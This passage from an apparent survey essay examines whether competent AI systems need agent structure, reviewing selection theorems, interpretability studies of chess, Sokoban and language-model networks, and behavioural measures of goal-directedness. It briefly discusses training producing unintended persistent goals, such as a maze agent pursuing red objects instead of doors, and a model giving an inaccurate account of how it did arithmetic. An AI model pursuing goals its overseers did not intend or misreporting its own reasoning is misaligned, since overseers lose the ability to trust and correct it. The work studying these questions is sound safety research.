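The argument is convincing for tasks with many different surprises, partly because succeeding at them is so close to what Soares means by wanting. It is weaker for tasks that are merely long. A program could operate a factory whistle on a fixed timetable for ten years without having to work around an obstacle. People can also handle obstacles themselves and give the system a series of short, predictable jobs.

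In the terms of the agent structure problem, Soares's conclusion is about agent-like behaviour. An argument from that behaviour to agent structure is still missing. The room controller with a running sum shows a very narrow version of the behaviour without a planner, since it returns the temperature to its target after any constant push.

### Supplied goals and persistent goals

A supplied goal is part of the input. A system may pursue it despite obstacles during one task, but it drops the goal when the input changes. A persistent goal continues to influence the system's actions across tasks.

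The robot with a planner has all three parts of agent structure, but someone else supplies its targets. If someone enters a new target square, the robot heads there and does nothing more to reach the old one. The only preference it keeps from one target to the next is for shorter routes.

Training can also produce a persistent goal that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might competently head for the wrong thing. The example is hypothetical. They also acknowledge that they assume a system with internal search will have a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

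Soares's argument applies equally to goals that someone else supplies. A system with a year-long assignment has to keep working towards its target for a year, but someone else may have chosen that target and be able to replace it. If the assignment lasts as long as the system runs, the system behaves as it would if the goal were its own, unless someone tries to change the assignment.

Testing a system on many supplied goals can give evidence that it lacks certain persistent goals of its own. For example, a system that always makes a detour to touch red objects will fail at goals such as "reach the far corner without touching anything red", so its regret will be high on a test that includes them. Low regret on a broad set of goals therefore limits how often a persistent goal can override the supplied ones during the test. The system could still have a persistent goal that only decides between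 equally good routes, or one that affects its behaviour only in situations outside the test.

### The missing selection theorems

The selection theorems of 2025 and 2026 do not fill these gaps. *General agents contain world models* compares its 2025 theorem with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem instead recovers a world model from a policy and its goal. Because someone has to supply the goal, the theorem cannot establish that the system has one of its own. Yamin and colleagues also supply the goal and assume that whatever produces rewards is the same in every environment.

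*What Capable Agents Must Know* extends its theorem about memory to hidden conditions that change the best answer to a question, such as whether a machine is in its day or night mode. To keep its average regret low, a system must usually track which condition holds, but it does not have to prefer one condition to the other. Nayebi compares persistent variables that track such conditions to moods, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about feelings.

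A system may be able to choose the best actions for a supplied goal without enough information about the goal to evaluate every outcome. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) examines systems that compress their goals into a code. Suppose a robot receives its goal as a photograph, and a state has a value of 0 only if it matches the goal exactly. If two different goals had the same code, a state that matched the first would get a value of 0 for both, even though it doesn't match the second. A code that preserves every value must therefore keep every detail of the photograph, including the lighting. But a code that only has to preserve the best actions can leave out the lighting if it never affects where the robot should go.

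Even with a limit on memory and a varied class of environments, a selection theorem for planners would have to show that a small system succeeding through long computation is generating plans and comparing their outcomes. A theorem about persistent goals would need a different test, because when goals are supplied as input, a system does best by switching completely whenever that input changes.

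## What is inside networks that play games well without search?

No theorem shows that a competent system must plan, but researchers can check whether particular systems do. Games are convenient for this because researchers can train a network to play without a search program and then examine what it has learned. The clearest result comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, where a small network learned to plan routes before moving and then follow them. Chess networks also represent future moves in some difficult positions, but they don't always play the move that this look-ahead supports.

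### A chess network trained on a search engine's scores

Conventional chess programs choose moves by searching. Stockfish, one of the strongest, tries sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best result it can force. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this a network could reproduce without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, each an estimate of the player's chance of winning after a particular move.

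They then trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the scores. The largest has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Given a position and one legal move, it estimates the chance of winning in a single pass through its layers. An ordinary program runs the network on every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest estimate.

In fast games against people on Lichess, this player reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs. It included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations:

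| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with a search of 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The 412-point rating gap between the transformer and Stockfish means that Stockfish should win about 91% of the available points in games between them. Search during play therefore still helps a great deal, even for a player with a very good network.

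The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Several moves would have estimated chances of winning close to 100%, and because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between different ways of winning. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from search in games that were already won.

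The transformer is not a lookup table. New games soon reach positions that are not in the training data, which contained only 1.33% of the puzzle positions. The network also has just one parameter for every 57 scores it trained on. It could still consist of a very large number of heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues measured its play but did not examine its internals.

### Unusual positions and altered rules

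A player that relied on familiar patterns should do worse in strange positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to output Stockfish's preferred move directly. They first removed some kinds of position from the training data, such as those where one side has three queens. They also let the network output illegal moves, to test whether it had learned the rules.

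| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97% | 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90% | 2% |

The network's ability to follow the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves. Some of the fall in the last column occurs because many moves are about equally good at the start of a game, not because the network played worse. In the shuffled starting positions, 89% of its choices were among Stockfish's top ten, though such positions have only about 20 legal moves, compared with 14% in the positions full of knights.

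Whole games show a similar weakness. In Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, the smallest transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 1539 against other programs, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings come from different sets of games, so the drop is approximate. Mészáros and colleagues also tested Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Their network partly adapted to the variants but was weaker than programs that search.

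In Horde, the network's input describes the board but not the new goal. A search program can play the variant once a programmer changes the rule for who has won. The network has no place for a programmer to make that change, much like the robot that stored action values for a single target.

These failures suggest that the chess transformers depend heavily on patterns from ordinary games. They do not rule out lookahead, because a planner that judges strange positions poorly would also choose bad moves.

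### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

To find out whether a chess network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the activations of Leela's move network with the engine's search switched off. The network has 15 layers, each with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

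The study used puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, in which only one move wins, Leela finds it, and a smaller network does not. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles met these criteria. In one, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela only has to output the knight move, so the study tested whether it also represents the rook move that makes the sacrifice work.

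In one test, called activation patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly so that a different move became best, then copied one square's activations from the altered position into the original. In the middle layers, the square where the player's next piece would land, such as h4, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, the equivalent cut was from 50% to 37%.

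They also found how some of this information travels. A transformer moves information between squares through parts called attention heads, each with 4,096 connections from one square to another. In one head in layer 12, a single connection often carried information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the first move. In more than 10% of the puzzles, cutting this connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once usually had a much smaller effect.

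Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the landing square of the later move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

These tests are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in the selected puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a planner would. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined the same network on 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the probe was much less accurate at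 that distance.

However, the mechanism depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, which happened in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. In some other types, no single head mattered much. Leela's look-ahead may be a set of methods for particular kinds of tactics rather than one general search procedure.

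### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Look-ahead can work inside Leela without determining the move it plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the network's final choice was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those required only two moves by the player.

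They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. They argue that the last layers favour safe moves, which is usually sensible but wrong when the winning line starts with a sacrifice, as it did in 87% of these puzzles. To test this, they adjusted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72% of the puzzles.

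After the adjustment, the network solved 519 puzzles in a general set of 10,000 that it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved. The last layer is also useful overall, since without it the network's tournament rating would fall from 2268 to 1670.

Leela's training does not reward these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues tested the same puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and it gave the winning move an average weight of 93%. The network had learned patterns that work in most games and applied them to positions where they fail.

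The network has a second output, which estimates the result of the game from a given position. In 97% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the two estimates would have chosen correctly. Leela's network can estimate the value of a position, but it does not reliably use these estimates to compare moves before choosing one.

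*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Removing a white pawn irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability of the correct move to 92%. A program that looked one move ahead would find the checkmate with or without the pawn.

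Lin and colleagues also broke down the network's calculations into features that people can often interpret, such as "squares this bishop can reach". They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two highest-scoring moves and found an average overlap of only 7%. This fits the idea that the network evaluates several moves in parallel, as a planner might. But the network is designed to calculate each move's score from the squares where the piece starts and lands, so some separation is likely even without planning.

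### A Sokoban network that plans

Both chess networks learned from data that a search program had produced. The Sokoban networks learned by trial and error, so they are a better test of whether planning can develop without a planner to copy.

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small maze and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. AI systems are usually tested on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. Without a limit on the size of the grid, the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE.

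In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a network for such tasks without building in a world model or a planning procedure. The network is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next, and it passes information through the same layers several times before each move. The designers hoped the network would learn from ordinary training to use this extra computation for planning.

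In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind with three layers and three passes per move. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

Researchers looked for plans by using probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. "Never" was also a possible answer. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, but did far better than a probe given the board itself. Across the whole grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

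Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. At each step, they added the activation pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one, until the network had taken that turn. If the activations really guided the network's moves, it should now take the long route and still solve the level:

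| Edited plan | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Where the player walks | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| Where the player pushes a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random patterns sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the difference is large, and the probes decoded new routes that matched the edits.

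### Why extra time helps

Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers, and the plans they decoded with probes became more accurate. A network that only looked up stored responses would gain nothing from the extra passes. During training, their network began to solve more levels with extra time at about the same stage as the probes began to find reliable plans.

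In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their network often moved in circles at the start of a level before touching a box, which gave it extra time to plan. They showed that training encouraged this. The network's plans became longer and better over the first few steps and predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance.

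Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network has separate maps of the grid for different directions. A high value on one square of the "right" map means that if a box is there, the player will push it right. That push would move the box one square to the right, so the network's learned connections extend the route to that square. Other connections extend routes backwards from the targets. Negative values can also spread back along a route, which removes its last few steps and lets an alternative develop.

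Each connection reaches only nearby squares, so a long route takes several passes to build, which helps explain why time matters. The same connections also operate everywhere on the grid, which may be why Taufeeque and colleagues could extend their 2024 network to much larger levels than it had trained on.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct than the evidence that it follows them. Most of it is examples in which the decoded plan switches from a blocked route to a longer one that works, or from one target for a box to another. Bush and colleagues also give examples of plans adapting when walls appear or disappear during a level. The backward spread of negative values is further evidence, because it shows how the network can abandon part of a route.

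Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and in a recurrent one that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban is unusually favourable for this because the network's activations can form a map with one position for each square of the grid.

### What probes and interventions can establish

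A successful probe shows that someone can recover a fact from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, a robot that follows the left wall through a fixed maze has no plan, yet its position and heading determine every later turn. A powerful enough probe could learn the maze and predict the robot's next ten turns from those two facts.

Researchers guard against this by using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random networks or on the board itself. The Sokoban probes had only 160 parameters each, too few to work out a route through an unfamiliar level. These checks make it likely that the network calculated the plan, but the plan might still have no influence on what the network does.

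Interventions test for that influence. If changing the supposed plan changes the moves in the predicted way, the network probably uses it. The edits to whole routes in Sokoban are stronger evidence than most of the patching in Leela, because they produced a particular new course of action rather than just making the right answer less likely. But an edit can create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal play, so the network's response may not be typical.

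Negative results are harder to interpret. Cruz found that disrupting the landing square of the opponent's reply had little effect on Leela's choice, although probes could recover information about that square. The network might not use the information, or it might store a copy elsewhere. A negative result therefore rules out only the mechanism tested.

An intervention also shows that a mechanism has some influence on the network's move, but not that it decides the move. In the puzzles Sandmann and colleagues collected, the network did not choose the winning move, yet cutting the look-ahead connection still made that move less likely. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move.

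### How much agent structure the networks have

None of the three networks clearly has all three parts of agent structure:

| Network | World model | Planner | Value representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess transformer | Not tested | An outside program compares one score per move | Estimated chance of winning |
| Leela's move network | Effects of some future moves | Looks ahead in some positions, but other habits can prevail | Estimated result, not reliably used to choose moves |
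| Sokoban network | How pushes move boxes | Builds, revises and follows routes | No separate ranking of outcomes found |

The Sokoban network comes closest, but its planner and world model are not separate components, because the same connections encode the effect of a push and extend the route. It therefore lacks the modularity that Wentworth required, like Flint's example of a system that mixes the two jobs.

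The network's goal is also hard to locate. The targets are part of the input and can be anywhere on the grid, but the task is always to put boxes on them. Nobody has shown that the network could be given a different task, such as keeping every box off the targets, and plan for it with the same machinery. The preference for boxes on targets may exist only in the connections that start routes at targets.

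### Does one game count as many environments?

Chess has an enormous number of positions, but its rules and goal never change. The 530 million positions in the training data are better described as different starting points in one environment than as 530 million environments. A network can therefore learn the rules and the aim of checkmate during training without having to represent them in a form it could revise.

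Sokoban levels are more plausibly different environments, like the mazes in Altair's example. The walls differ from one level to the next, so a sequence of moves that solves one level can make another unsolvable. But the levels differ only in layout, with the same rules for pushing boxes and the same objective throughout.

The Sokoban results fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training favours search when there are too many layouts to handle one by one. They do not show that search is necessary, because they cover only a few networks, and others might do equally well without planning.

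The chess transformer could also have learned to look ahead, so it isn't a convincing counterexample. Jenner and colleagues point out that it is similar to Leela's network in design and strength. A convincing counterexample would have to match the Sokoban network on unfamiliar levels, and researchers would have to understand it well enough to explain how it finds its moves without comparing plans.

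## Are today's language models competent without being agents?

Language models are promising candidates for competence without agent structure. They handle far more kinds of task than a chess or Sokoban network, and developers start by training them only to predict text, which does not obviously require a planner or goals. However, the systems that now complete long tasks combine a further-trained model with software that supplies a goal, a memory and a way to act, and this combination has a working version of every part of agent structure. It is less clear how much of that structure is in the network itself, where researchers have found both simple heuristics and some looking ahead.

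### From text predictor to working system

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in existing text, such as books, web pages and computer code.

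A base model contains a lot of information about the results of actions, because text describes them. Training gives it less pressure to learn the effects of its own outputs, since the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. This training also does not favour one outcome over another. If a prompt contains the first 20 moves of a chess game between beginners, the best prediction of the next move may well be a blunder. Even a base model with the information to find a grandmaster's move would then have a higher error if it predicted that move.

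The best-known version of this idea is *Simulators* (2022), by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. The essay compares a base model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. The same model can continue one prompt with a general's plan for a siege and another with the defenders' plan to break it. On this view, both characters behave like agents, but the model itself has neither character's goal.

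The simulator reading explains why a base model's apparent goals change with the prompt, but not how the network produces its outputs. To continue the general's letter well, the network has to use some information about what the general wants and what would achieve it. It might do this by working out a plan for the general, or just by recognising a familiar kind of letter.

Most models in use are further trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or a person scores its answers, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. An early token can become more likely because of a success hundreds of tokens later, so this training can reward steering towards an outcome.

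Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They may propose an approach, work out where it leads, reject it and try another, which fits the definition of a planner well. But the text may not show how the model reached its answer. It is harder to tell whether training has also left a lasting ranking of outcomes in the network. The rule that scored the answers was part of the training software, and the model may have learned only which steps usually work.

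A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a language model in a loop and gives it memory, tools and a task. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the division of work between the software and the model. The software assembles a prompt from the user's goal, a list of tools and the results so far. The model replies with reasoning and a request, such as one for a web search. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition. It also determines which tools are available, when to retry and what to remember.

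The parts of agent structure therefore sit in different places:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Inside a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | In the network, learned from descriptions of actions | In the network, adjusted by the results of its own attempts | Also in stored notes and tool results |
| Planner | Not directly rewarded in training | Written reasoning can compare options | Written reasoning, plus retries and checks in the software |
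| Value representation | Goals of characters in the text | Possibly some lasting preferences | A goal in the prompt, and often a test of success in the software |

If an engineer replaces the goal in the prompt and clears the stored notes, the scaffolded system pursues the new goal with no trace of the old one. Its value representation is easy to find and change, like the setting on a satellite navigation system. From outside, the model also resembles the search component that Wentworth required, since it accepts a wide range of goals and returns plans. But it has no separate world model for the planner to query, so it does not meet his full standard.

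The division also makes it hard to credit the network alone with the system's competence. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on prompt format, how the software stores memory, and the rules for retrying. A scaffolded system is not a clear counterexample to the claim that competence requires agent structure, because engineers have supplied some of that structure.

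### The lookup-table theory

Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. The name is not literal, because a table covering long prompts would be impossibly large. The theory predicts that a task's rarity affects models more than it affects people. For example, a person who plays chess well should be only somewhat worse at a version with slightly different rules, whereas a language model should be far worse.

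The theory could also explain why models fail more often at long tasks. A long task has more parts, so it is more likely to include a rare one. If each part had a 2% chance of being too unusual for the model, the model would complete about 82% of tasks with ten parts but only 13% of tasks with a hundred.

Cunningham's notes include no test of the chess example, and the theory is hard to refute without a measure of "sufficiently similar". The theory also allows a model to succeed at a rare task by splitting it into common ones, such as a multiplication and a question about the capital of Bolivia. This exception could cover many tasks. Someone who can break any new problem into familiar steps and put them in the right order is planning, even if every step is routine.

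Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, ran a test much like the one Cunningham imagined. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the pieces around it. Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions in which the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 under both sets of rules. The models' moves reduced their estimated chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

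This is good evidence that habits from ordinary chess influence the models' moves. It is weaker evidence of their general ability to play atomic chess, because Co and Konuganti chose positions where those habits would be harmful, and the effect was hidden in unfiltered positions. The models also used the rules they were given, since their performance collapsed without them. Models repeatedly worked out correctly that a move would fail under atomic rules and then played it anyway. Leela's move network had a similar weakness, because its look-ahead did not always determine its move.

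### Many shallow circuits

In a more detailed version of the theory, the network stores circuits rather than answers. A circuit is a small computation that the network can apply to many inputs. A large model might hold an enormous number of them, overlapping in the same parameters. Each run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred, so no circuit can carry out a long search in a single run. On this account, a model is capable because it has many circuits and can combine them, and it doesn't need a general planner.

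The account fits the common observation that when an attempt fails, language models often switch to another standard approach instead of using the details of the failure to construct a new one. A system that picks from a large stock of shallow procedures would probably behave this way.

Written reasoning is the main difficulty for this account, because it lets a model run its network thousands of times on one problem. Each new token carries little information, at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 tokens to choose from. But the model's memory also includes activations from earlier positions, which later runs can use. A long enough series of shallow steps can carry out a deep search. The route-finding program in the two-room grid was a planner even though each of its steps was simple.

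Shallow individual circuits make it less likely that a model searches extensively before producing a single token, but the whole system could still plan when it reasons at length.

### How models do arithmetic

The best evidence for heuristics comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without written reasoning. They wanted to know whether the models memorise answers or use a general method, such as subtracting one column of digits at a time.

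They found neither. In Llama3-8B, a small share of the neurons, about 200 in each of 16 layers, was enough to account for most of the performance on each type of calculation. (A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer calculates.) Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One responds strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range.

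Several patterns together can identify the answer even when no single one does. Suppose one neuron supports every answer from 150 to 180, another supports answers from 155 to 165, and a third supports answers that end in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. The network adds up many such contributions and gives the answer with the highest total.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern. They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several patterns. Switching off the neurons for several relevant patterns at once lowered accuracy much more.

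This "bag of heuristics" takes far less storage than memorising each answer. There are 501,501 subtractions of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 with non-negative results, and each heuristic helps with many of them. But unlike column subtraction, the method does not guarantee a correct answer every time.

The result has two limits. These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work on separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with one token per digit might use a different method. The models also had to answer immediately. With written reasoning or a calculator, a system can follow a reliable procedure even if its immediate guesses come from heuristics.

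### Predicting orbits without gravity

Heuristics can also produce extremely accurate predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated series of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in later positions in unfamiliar solar systems.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned something equivalent, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them did not include the distance. The same search found the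 correct law when they applied it to a model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

They found a similar gap in networks trained on Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, a network often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the correct one. It had kept only the distinctions needed for its original task.

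In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits largely to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it only partly learned this. Liu and colleagues found that it represented a circular orbit as four blurred clusters of points.

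The researchers replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A transformer given a long record of earlier positions then learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's account.

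Either method predicts an undisturbed planet's future well. If a passing object knocks the planet into a new orbit, a method that fits one ellipse to the whole record would mix positions from before and after the collision. A method based on forces needs only the latest positions, so it can follow the new orbit at once. Only the force-based method would be much use to a planner choosing how to push the planet.

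These experiments show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a world model of the kind an agent needs. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which train on far more varied material, including physics textbooks. The experiments are consistent with *General agents contain world models*, because its theorem applies to systems that achieve many goals by acting, and the orbit network takes no actions.

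### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The strongest evidence of look-ahead inside a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit".

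Lindsey and colleagues found that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only at the end. Features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

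The intervention changed the words leading up to the last one as well as the last word itself, so the network had used a possible ending to choose the steps towards it. Similarly, editing the planned route in Sokoban produced a particular new course of action.

This look-ahead meets only part of the definition of a planner. The model held more than one candidate ending, but the experiment did not show that it predicted how each complete line would turn out and compared the results. The plan also covered just one line. The example does not show that the model had a goal of its own either. Guessing the rhyme early makes it easier to predict a poem word by word, so ordinary text prediction could have produced the look-ahead.

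The same model uses something like a bag of heuristics for addition. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the total while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the usual method of carrying the one. So the same network can look ahead in one task and combine heuristics in another, and its own explanation doesn't reliably show which it did.

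*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that discoveries about the internal workings of models make it increasingly hard to see the models as tables of responses or collections of shallow rules. The poetry result supports this, but the arithmetic result, which comes from similar methods, supports a middle position. The networks contain mechanisms more general than stored answers, but researchers have not shown that these mechanisms form a single planner that a network uses for everything.

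### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Another approach is to measure how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) asked how much better an observer could predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. For each level of success at the goal, their method uses the maximum-entropy policy, which is the most random policy that achieves that level. This adds no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it. The score is the improvement in prediction over assuming that every action is equally likely.

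Suppose a robot repeatedly reaches a fork, and it can see a parcel that is equally often on the left and on the right. If it always turns towards the parcel, assuming that it wants parcels predicts every turn, and the score is 1 bit per turn. If it turns towards the parcel 90% of the time, the score is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

If it always turns right, it reaches the parcel half the time. Its turns are perfectly predictable, but the assumption about parcels doesn't help to predict them, so the score is 0.

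When the goal is unknown, an observer can try several goals and keep the best score. The list of goals has to be limited, because some utility function fits any fixed behaviour perfectly, including that of Shah's twitching robot. The measure also gives the same score to a planner and to a lookup table that copies it, so it can identify agent-like behaviour but not agent structure.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) asked whether models make full use of their abilities when given a goal. They separately tested each skill that a task required, estimated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with the model's actual result. For example, a model might be able to measure blocks and compare their heights, yet build a low tower because it took too few measurements.

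Most of the models fell short of what their skills allowed. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompting the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. This method usefully separates a lack of ability from a failure to apply it. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a shortfall could come from poor planning as well as weak pursuit of the goal.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

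Errors might reveal a goal that ordinary success conceals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average response, and variance measures how much its responses differ from one attempt to the next. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance.

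One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because those tasks were harder. But among attempts at the same task, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although they scored about as well as the shorter ones.

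Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

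Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They also argued that only a tiny share of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective, so a model is unlikely to become an optimiser without considerable effort. This argument is weak on its own, because developers don't choose networks at random. They make this kind of effort when they train models to complete tasks.

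The measure can also mislead. In the programming tasks, a model either passes or fails each unit test. If it passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 90%, compared with 10% for a model that passes 10% of the time. The better model's failures look less like the pursuit of a goal only because it fails less consistently. This does not explain the result of comparing long and short attempts at the same task, since their scores were similar.

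Bias also doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. For example, a model that has learned a false date will give that date every time. Conversely, a system's actions could vary a great deal while it pursued a single goal, just as a chess player can vary the opening but always try to win.

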